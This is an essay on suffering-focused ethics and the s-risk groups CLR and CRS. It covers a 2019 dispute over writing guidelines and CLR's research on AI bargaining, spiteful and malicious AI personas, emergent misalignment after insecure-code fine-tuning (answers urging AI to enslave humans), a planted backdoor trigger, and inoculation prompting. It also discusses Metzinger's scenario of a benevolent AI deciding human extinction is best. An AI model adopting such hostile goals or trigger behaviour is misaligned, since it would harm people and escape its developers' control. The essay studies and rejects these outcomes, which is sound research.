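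Preventing extinction has a more ambiguous effect because it makes every kind of populated future more likely. Althaus and Gloor compare it to buying lottery tickets, some of which carry terrible prizes. The tickets are worth buying only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio your values require for happiness to outweigh suffering.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a flourishing future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, an s-risk future holds 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness, and extinction holds neither. Project A moves 1 percentage point of probability from extinction to flourishing. Project B moves only 0.1 point, from the s-risk future to flourishing. If suffering has weight w, as in the formula for weak negative utilitarianism, the projects are worth:

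A = 0.01 × (1,000 − 10w) = 10 − 0.1w

B = 0.001 × (1,000 − 10w + 1,000w) = 1 + 0.99w

| Weight on suffering | Value of A | Value of B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (classical utilitarianism) | 9.9 | 1.99 | A |
| w = 3 | 9.7 | 3.97 | A |
| w = 10 | 9 | 10.9 | B |
| w = 100 | 0 | 100 | B |
| Only suffering counts | −0.1 | 0.99 | B |

B is the better choice once w, the weight given to suffering relative to happiness, exceeds about 8.3. Someone who thinks suffering is three times as important as happiness would still choose A, which prevents extinction. If only suffering counts, A does slight harm, because the flourishing future contains some suffering and extinction contains none.

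The result also depends heavily on how much each project can achieve. If B moved a full percentage point, as A does, B would be worth 10 + 9.9w and would beat A even for a classical utilitarian. If B moved only 0.01 point, w would have to exceed about 50. So someone who thinks s-risks are easy enough to reduce can choose to work on them without holding any special view about suffering.

Gloor roughly estimated that the real threshold, for comparing extreme suffering with extreme happiness, was about 100, or perhaps 1,000 to be conservative. Most people who find suffering only somewhat more important than happiness would fall below that. Vinding's guess of 3,650 days of bliss for one day of agony exceeds both figures.

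One reader objected that "downside-focused" groups people who have little in common. Someone who gives suffering slightly more weight agrees with classical utilitarians about nearly every outcome, but disagrees with absolute negative utilitarians about whether humanity should survive. Gloor answered that he grouped views by the work they recommend. That is reasonable for planning research, but it hides a conflict. In the example, a person with w = 10 and a person who counts only suffering both choose B, but the first would be glad if someone else carried out A, while the second would regret it.

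Gloor applied his argument mainly to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thought it roughly 80 to 90 per cent likely that such a catastrophe would only delay space colonisation, because survivors would rebuild. Preventing these catastrophes would therefore make colonisation somewhat more likely, which is bad on downside-focused views. But it would also avoid a recovery that might leave the world with worse values and fiercer arms races. He concluded, without much confidence, that this work was unpromising for reducing suffering and possibly harmful.

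AI was his main exception. An AI that wiped out humanity could then colonise space itself, and if it was indifferent to suffering, it would create suffering minds whenever they were useful. Work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would make this less likely. But Gloor also worried about near misses. For example, an AI that aimed to create as many happy minds as possible might create an enormous number of minds in conditions that made some of them miserable, whereas an AI with a random goal would have less reason to create any. He therefore favoured approaches to alignment that guard against the worst failures first.

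### Doubts about likelihood, influence and measurement

Althaus and Gloor dispute that s-risks are too unlikely to work on. They argue that an s-risk could come about in many separate ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If there were ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one would be about 9.6 per cent. They also cite factory farming, where technology increased suffering although few people wanted that. DiGiovanni notes that the number of land animals killed for meat grew from at least 10 billion a year around 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020.

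The argument from precedent is stronger than the argument from adding up many unlikely routes to an s-risk. Ten routes with a one-in-a-million chance each would give only one chance in 100,000, and nobody has good estimates for the individual routes. There are also many ways for the future to go well. Gloor thinks extremely good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones, because people will try to bring about the good ones, while the bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction. Their case for working on s-risks therefore rests more on how bad these outcomes would be and how few people work on them than on how likely they are. In 2016 the institute knew of no other organisation that focused mainly on s-risks, so some of the easiest ways to reduce them were probably still available.

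A further doubt is whether anyone alive today can predictably influence such distant events. An action that seems helpful now could have the opposite effect after a few centuries of unforeseen consequences. DiGiovanni's answer is to look for "persistent states", conditions that would last a very long time once the world entered them. An AI powerful enough to prevent others from changing its goals could create one. If people can foresee which state is more likely to lead to s-risks, they only have to predict events up to when the world enters it. Alternatively, they can help later generations, who will know more, by spreading norms against actions that risk immense suffering.

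This makes the problem smaller, but someone still has to judge which states are dangerous, which DiGiovanni concedes may be very hard. Althaus and Gloor add that avoiding broad classes of bad outcomes could be easier than achieving a utopia, which requires getting nearly everything right. That seems plausible, but they offer little evidence for it, even though the worked example shows how much depends on it.

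The third doubt concerns computers. In 2017, as Timelines records, Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute criticised the Foundational Research Institute's view of consciousness. Tomasik holds that "consciousness" is a loose category, like "table" or "life", whose boundaries we have to decide for ourselves. Johnson objected that people who accept this cannot settle disagreements about who suffers. For example, Tomasik thinks animals suffer a great deal, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also understands consciousness in terms of computation, is confident that they don't. Johnson added that there is no objective way to tell which computation a physical object performs, so that under some far-fetched interpretation even shaking a bag of popcorn simulates a person being tortured.

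Members of the institute replied that Tomasik's view was not its official position and that much of their research did not assume it. Max Daniel, then its executive director, said that people can talk about tables even though the word "table" is vague. Gloor argued that even a 5 per cent credence that digital minds can suffer would be reason enough to take the risk seriously, because there could be so many of them.

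Gloor's reply addresses whether computers can suffer at all, but not how to measure their suffering. Researchers who cannot tell which programs suffer cannot easily tell whether a change to an AI system makes things better or worse. Some s-risks, such as spreading wild animals to other planets, don't involve digital minds. But the foundation confirmed in 2020 that most of the s-risks it had in mind did, so this objection affects the core of its work. The objection is weaker against efforts to prevent deliberate cruelty or destructive conflict, which people can oppose without an exact theory of consciousness.

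### Why these groups reject causing extinction

For several reasons, Gloor and his colleagues firmly reject the inference that if preventing extinction might do slight harm, causing it would do good.

One reason is moral uncertainty. Population ethics is so contested that most people who find a suffering-focused view plausible should also take seriously the views on which extinction would be a terrible loss. If humanity survives, later generations will also have the chance to find out which views are right.

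Another is cooperation. Suppose a future would be wonderful except that 1 per cent of its people live in misery. Nearly everyone could support relieving that misery, but hardly anyone would support preventing the whole future. People who want to reduce suffering therefore achieve more by working with those who want humanity to flourish than by opposing them. Gloor also thinks that, even if cooperation brought no advantage, morality would include a duty to respect other people's life goals, and most people's goals require the world to go on.

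Attempts to cause extinction would also very likely fail or backfire, and so plausibly lead to more suffering, according to *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019). Gloor's estimate about recovery supports this, because a catastrophe that left survivors would probably delay space colonisation and make its eventual form worse. Such an attempt would also turn people against everyone who works on s-risks, who would then be shut out of AI research.

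These are good reasons for anyone in the real world, but they don't fully answer Smart's thought experiment, in which the ruler's weapon cannot fail and nobody would be left to cooperate with afterwards. The remaining reasons are moral uncertainty and the duty to respect other people's goals, and a strict negative utilitarian who was certain of the theory would accept neither.

### The two guidelines of 2019

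The foundation wrote its guidelines in March 2019 for people who write about the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective. Its main worry was that someone could be dangerous if they held three beliefs together: that the future will contain more bad than good, that they should maximise expected value by their own lights whatever other people think, and that they should act on their ideas literally and creatively. The foundation considered the third belief central to effective altruism and didn't want to discourage it, so it asked writers to argue against the second and to do less to promote the first.

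In advice covering blogs, talks, books and scholarly publications, Vollmer and colleagues recommended writing about ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning how the future could be bad overall. They said anyone who did discuss that larger question should go beyond academic norms in including some of the best arguments against their own position. Such writers should also promote compromise and put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. Vollmer and colleagues advised choosing honesty where it conflicted with cooperation.

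According to the document, most researchers focused on reducing suffering believed "the long-term future will be very positive on empirical grounds". They expected far more happiness than suffering but still gave priority to the suffering. The document concludes that the best case for s-risk work rests on fairly strong moral assumptions or on the neglect of the problem.

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of effective altruist causes, wrote the companion document for organisations concerned with existential risk, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). He asked them to acknowledge that humanity could survive and still have a future with a great deal of suffering. He also asked them to say when a claim assumes that future lives will be good on average, or that the existence of many flourishing generations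 is very valuable, and to discuss ways of preventing astronomical harms where appropriate. Bostrom, Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill and several leading organisations endorsed the document. Under both sets of guidelines, people who commit or advocate serious violence for the greater good are unwelcome in effective altruism.

### Knutsson's charge

Knutsson (2019) attacked this arrangement in an essay that October. He had once worked at the institute, and after seeing the guidelines in July he had asked it to remove him from its website. Also in July, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded the foundation $1,000,000 over two years. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant, and the foundation's guidelines suggested citing his dissertation, which argues that humanity's future is enormously valuable. Knutsson asked whether the money was partly meant to silence pessimistic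 views. He gathered from a conversation with a manager at the foundation that it might not have received the grant if it had not written guidelines.

Knutsson also described attempts to influence particular texts. Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, asked him whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The world destruction argument*, which a journal had already accepted. According to Knutsson, Torges's co-director Jonas Vollmer said he might have discouraged someone from publishing a forum post about the paper if it had used a "world destruction" framing. Knutsson did not accuse the foundation's staff of malice or claim to have conclusive evidence for everything he raised.

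Knutsson put his questions to both organisations. The Open Philanthropy Project replied that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. Torges first said he couldn't share further information and then that the foundation did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue, according to Knutsson's (2019) summary of their messages.

The Effective Altruism Foundation gave its own account that winter and published both documents. It considered itself responsible for ensuring that people who came to care about s-risks through its work also shared its commitment to cooperation and opposition to violence. It hoped that Beckstead's guidelines would give s-risks a larger place in effective altruism. It admitted that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the guidelines sooner. It also expected them to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the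 Open Philanthropy grant as an example.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter called the exchange lopsided. The commenter said that people worried about existential risk only had to mention terrible futures, which they already wanted to avoid, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. The foundation answered that both documents included similar requests to acknowledge uncertainty, that balanced writing would persuade a larger number of effective altruists, and that it would review the arrangement after a year.

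The foundation's own account shows that it connected the guidelines with funding, but not that the funder made them a condition. Knutsson's complaint about debate is better supported. A writer who followed the advice would publish less, even in academic journals, on the legitimate philosophical question of whether the future will be bad overall. The foundation had a serious reason for caution, since a single violent reader could do great harm. But it kept the guidelines private at first, so outsiders could not tell whether suffering-focused writers had changed their minds about the future or had agreed to say less about it.

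## What the organisations do about AI, 2021 to 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now states openly on its *About us* page that its primary ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, including that of animals and of any artificial minds that may exist in the future. It holds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. It also describes its outlook as "commonsensical value pluralism", which leaves room for other values, and stresses cooperation with people who disagree.

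Strict negative utilitarianism does not allow these qualifications, and it counts the suffering a marathon runner chooses the same as a prisoner's. CLR's wording is consistent with a weak form of the theory with a large w, but also with a threshold for the worst suffering or a duty like Mayerfeld's. People who disagree about whether humanity's survival is good on balance could all accept this wording.

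CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. It now mainly researches how AI systems bargain with each other and what character traits they pick up in training.

### Bargaining without a real war

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, starts from the worry that advanced AIs may be able to make binding commitments that others can verify. An AI could, for example, hand a negotiation to a successor built to follow fixed instructions. If two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can see what the other has done, the demands add up to 120 per cent and neither successor can back down. Each AI could have promised to withdraw its demand in such a case, but might not have done so because the other could exploit the promise by demanding more.

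Suppose two AIs are competing for a resource worth 100. A war would destroy 80 of it, and each side would have an even chance of winning the remaining 20. If the AIs instead agree beforehand to simulate the war and honour the result, the winner gets the whole 100.

| What happens | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand 60 and fight a real war | 10 | 10 |
| Both demand 60 and honour a simulated war | 50 | 50 |
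| A demands 60 and B gives in | 60 | 40 |
| B demands 60 and A gives in | 40 | 60 |

Both AIs still demand 60, and they don't have to agree on what a fair division would be. If their demands had been compatible, the agreement would have changed nothing. This makes it a safe Pareto improvement. By DiGiovanni's definition, a change to how parties bargain qualifies if every party does at least as well with it as without it, for all the original strategies considered. Caspar Oesterheld, a former CLR researcher, and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022.

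A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. For example, a rival might threaten to torture a group of people unless the AI that protects them hands over resources. Before any threat arises, the AI's designers could make it care slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the construction of plain metal spheres, than about preventing torture. The rival could then extract as much by threatening to build spheres, and if it carried out that threat, nobody would be tortured. This works only if the AI gives in to the new threat as readily as to the old one and the rival finds the new threat no harder to carry out.

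### Why an AI might refuse

A deal that benefits everyone once they have adopted it may still be one that some of them refuse to join, because a less destructive war makes high demands less risky. Suppose A thinks B will demand 60 with probability p and 40 otherwise. A can demand 40 and be sure of getting it, or demand 60 and risk a fight:

Real war: 60 × (1 − p) + 10 × p = 60 − 50p

Simulated war: 60 × (1 − p) + 50 × p = 60 − 10p

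With a real war, A gains by demanding 60 only if p is below 0.4. A always gains by demanding 60 if the war is simulated, since it then expects at least 50. If B had hoped to demand 60 from a cautious A that asked for only 40, the agreement would leave B 10 worse off.

One remedy is for A to make the demand it would have made if B had stayed out of the agreement. DiGiovanni also considers a stricter condition, under which A must make the demand it would have made if it had *known in advance* that B would stay out. Suppose A demands 60 whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded 50 if it had known B would stay out. A then meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

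AIs might also refuse because one that stays out might bargain harder against those known to accept such deals, or because AIs that all want a deal might insist on different ones. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) identifies conditions under which each party would choose to take part and end up no worse off than if it had given in completely. In the example, that guarantees each AI at least 40. Each party offers the other a fallback that is no better for the other than giving in. The simulated war doesn't qualify, because B would get 50 by resisting A's demand and only 40 by accepting it. The result also assumes that the parties commit independently, hold certain beliefs about those who refuse, and can verify how the others would have acted in different circumstances. Real AI systems may not meet these conditions.

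The agenda therefore focuses on keeping the option open. CLR plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments, overlook safe Pareto improvements when they would clearly help, or misunderstand them even after an explanation. The tests would start with conversations and then move to negotiations between AI agents. DiGiovanni also wants to persuade AI companies to avoid rules that could accidentally prevent safe Pareto improvements. For example, a ban on an AI changing its values without human approval would stop it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had already killed everyone who could approve the change.

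A third part of the agenda is to prepare AI systems to help with the research, although DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these concepts. By the summer, CLR had posted the first results from its tests and was building a benchmark, but its *Summer Update 2026* described progress as "bottlenecked" by very limited staff. CLR ran a four-week online course in August to find more researchers. By December, its *Research* page listed DiGiovanni's plans for 2027.

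A classical utilitarian, or anyone else who wants to avoid a ruinous war, could support this work. A strict negative utilitarian has more reason to hesitate, because the improvement is safe only for the parties who bargain, and their agreement could harm others. The simulated war saves 80 units of the resource, and if the winner used them to run programs that suffer, peace could lead to more suffering than war. Simulating the war in great detail might also create minds that suffer. The argument that this work reduces suffering therefore depends on the claim that threats and conflict between AIs would cause more suffering than the use of the resources saved by avoiding them.

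### Spiteful and indifferent AIs

DiGiovanni argues that AI alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks, because an AI that obeys a sadist could cause immense suffering, while a misaligned AI might have no use for beings that suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* accordingly treats some kinds of misaligned AI as worse than others. A malicious AI would be worse than one that is indifferent to us, and an AI that spreads into space would be worse than one that stays on Earth.

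A simple formula shows why malice is worse than indifference. Suppose an AI values an outcome at its own gain minus *s* times the other party's gain, where *s* measures spite, and it can give up 1 unit to make the other party lose 3. An indifferent AI, with *s* = 0, values this at −1 and doesn't do it. With *s* = 0.5, the value is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so the AI does it. Spite therefore gives an AI a reason to look for opportunities to cause suffering, which an indifferent AI would cause only when it served some other purpose.

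Spite could also prevent the bargains described above. Replacing the real war with a simulated one gains each side 40. At *s* = 1, an AI values this at 40 − 40 = 0 and has no reason to agree. In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk studied whether training models on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss makes them spiteful in other settings. It had not yet released the results when it published its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

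Much of CLR's experimental work has been about personas, bundles of related character traits that a language model displays. Its researchers suspect that when training reinforces one trait, the model may also adopt others that often accompany it in human writing. They worked with Jan Betley and others on a 2025 paper about what happens when a model learns to write insecure code.

Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on a later version of the research in *Nature*, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so over 80 per cent of the time. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0 per cent for the original. Some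 answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the wider misalignment did not appear. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered. Misalignment can also arise without harmful examples. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists an experiment in which GPT-4.1 learned to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

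These percentages do not measure sadism, because "misaligned" covers bad advice as well as hostility, and a chatbot that talks about enslaving people may not act on the idea. The experiments are still relevant to s-risks because they show that training can give a model a broadly hostile manner that nobody intended.

### Asking for the bad trait during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy for unwanted traits that models learn in training. They added an instruction asking for the trait to the training examples, then removed it when they tested the model. They argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere.

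In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the trained model used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40. When the researchers added the same instruction to the Spanish half, the trained model reliably answered in French.

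The instruction used against emergent misalignment was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, on examples of cheating at tasks, and on unpopular tastes, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code did not have this effect. The method also worked against a hidden trigger. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure examples containing a special phrase with 6,000 secure ones without it. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" largely stopped the phrase from setting off misaligned answers, so a developer would not need to know which phrase an attacker had planted.

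The remedy does not erase the trait. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about the security of the model's code could bring the misalignment back, even though it did not ask for malice. They tested the remedy only with training on example answers, not with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it does. In 2026, CLR researchers and others reported a refinement that adds the instruction to most examples but leaves it out of some known to be safe. When 5 per cent of the data was marked as safe and repeated until it made up a quarter of the training, the unwanted trait appeared no more than after training on clean data.

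In mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) decided to narrow its work on AI personas to malevolent ones. This brings the research closer to s-risks and away from problems such as bad code and bad advice, which any AI developer has commercial reasons to prevent. But CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges that the approach is a bet that powerful AI will resemble today's models. Later systems might be too alien to describe in terms of human character traits, or further training might erase the traits that earlier training instilled. Preventing malice could also increase other s-risks, and CLR is still working out when it would be safe to intervene.

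### The Center for Reducing Suffering

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded in 2020, takes a broader approach. In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Baumann argues that because we can't foresee which s-risk will occur, we should address conditions that make many of them more likely, such as malevolent leaders and bitter political conflict. He recommends extending moral concern to more kinds of beings, including animals and possible digital minds, improving politics, and working on AI. In *Reasoned Politics* (2022), Vinding asks people to separate arguments about values from arguments about which policies serve them. Baumann and Vinding rely less than CLR on predictions about how advanced AI will work, but it is harder to tell whether better politics has made any particular s-risk less likely.

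The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) also tries to bring new people into the field. Its plans for 2026 included a second round of its introductory fellowship on s-risks, meetings about suffering-focused ethics and the publication of Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose*, according to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It hoped to raise $200,000, enough for the equivalent of three full-time staff, and depended entirely on individual donors.

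CLR sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. Its funders include individual donors, Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Jonas Vollmer co-founded both CLR and Macroscopic Ventures.

Staff changes have made the work of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) harder. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Mia Taylor, who then became research director, left that August, and Tristan Cook remained as managing director. Daniel Tan, the lead researcher on inoculation prompting, began a sabbatical with another organisation in May 2026. By November, CLR's *Team* page listed nine staff and four research affiliates, with Tomasik among the advisers and Baumann on the board.

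### Blissful AIs and a benevolent end

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism", described in 2017 what a superintelligent AI might conclude if it gave priority to reducing suffering. In his scenario, the AI is benevolent and understands human minds better than we do. It finds that our lives contain more suffering than we admit, and that an evolved drive to go on existing prevents us from seeing this. It concludes that non-existence would be in our best interest. Metzinger offered this as a thought experiment, not a prediction or a plan.

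The AI replaces Smart's ruler with an agent that is neither cruel nor ignorant. Someone can still reject its conclusion by denying that an empty world is better for us, or by insisting that the AI would not be entitled to kill us even if it judged our interests correctly. CLR's pluralism is compatible with both answers. Its focus on *involuntary* suffering provides no further objection, because a painless death involves no suffering, even without consent.

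Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes a different accusation against classical utilitarians. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of effective altruism, has also attacked the hope that digital successors will replace us, calling it a form of support for human extinction.

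Three invented futures show which theories are open to these criticisms.

| Future | Happiness | Suffering | Classical value | Value if only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful AIs replace humanity | 10,000 | 10 | 9,990 | −10 |
| Humanity continues | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | −100 |
| No sentient beings exist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Classical utilitarianism ranks the blissful AIs first, as in Knutsson's replacement cases. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks the empty world first, so the criticism that a theory favours a cosmos full of bliss does not apply to it. It still ranks the AIs above humanity, because they suffer less. Weak negative utilitarianism also ranks the AIs above humanity at any w, and ranks them first if w is below 1,000. The broader criticism, that a theory supports sacrificing everyone alive for a better total, therefore applies to all three, but not to suffering-focused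 views that forbid killing people for that purpose.

The practical reasons against trying to cause extinction might not apply to a superintelligent AI, which could perhaps succeed and would not need anyone's cooperation. Only the moral reasons would then remain. Someone who gives priority to suffering therefore has good reason not to build an AI whose only goal is to minimise it.
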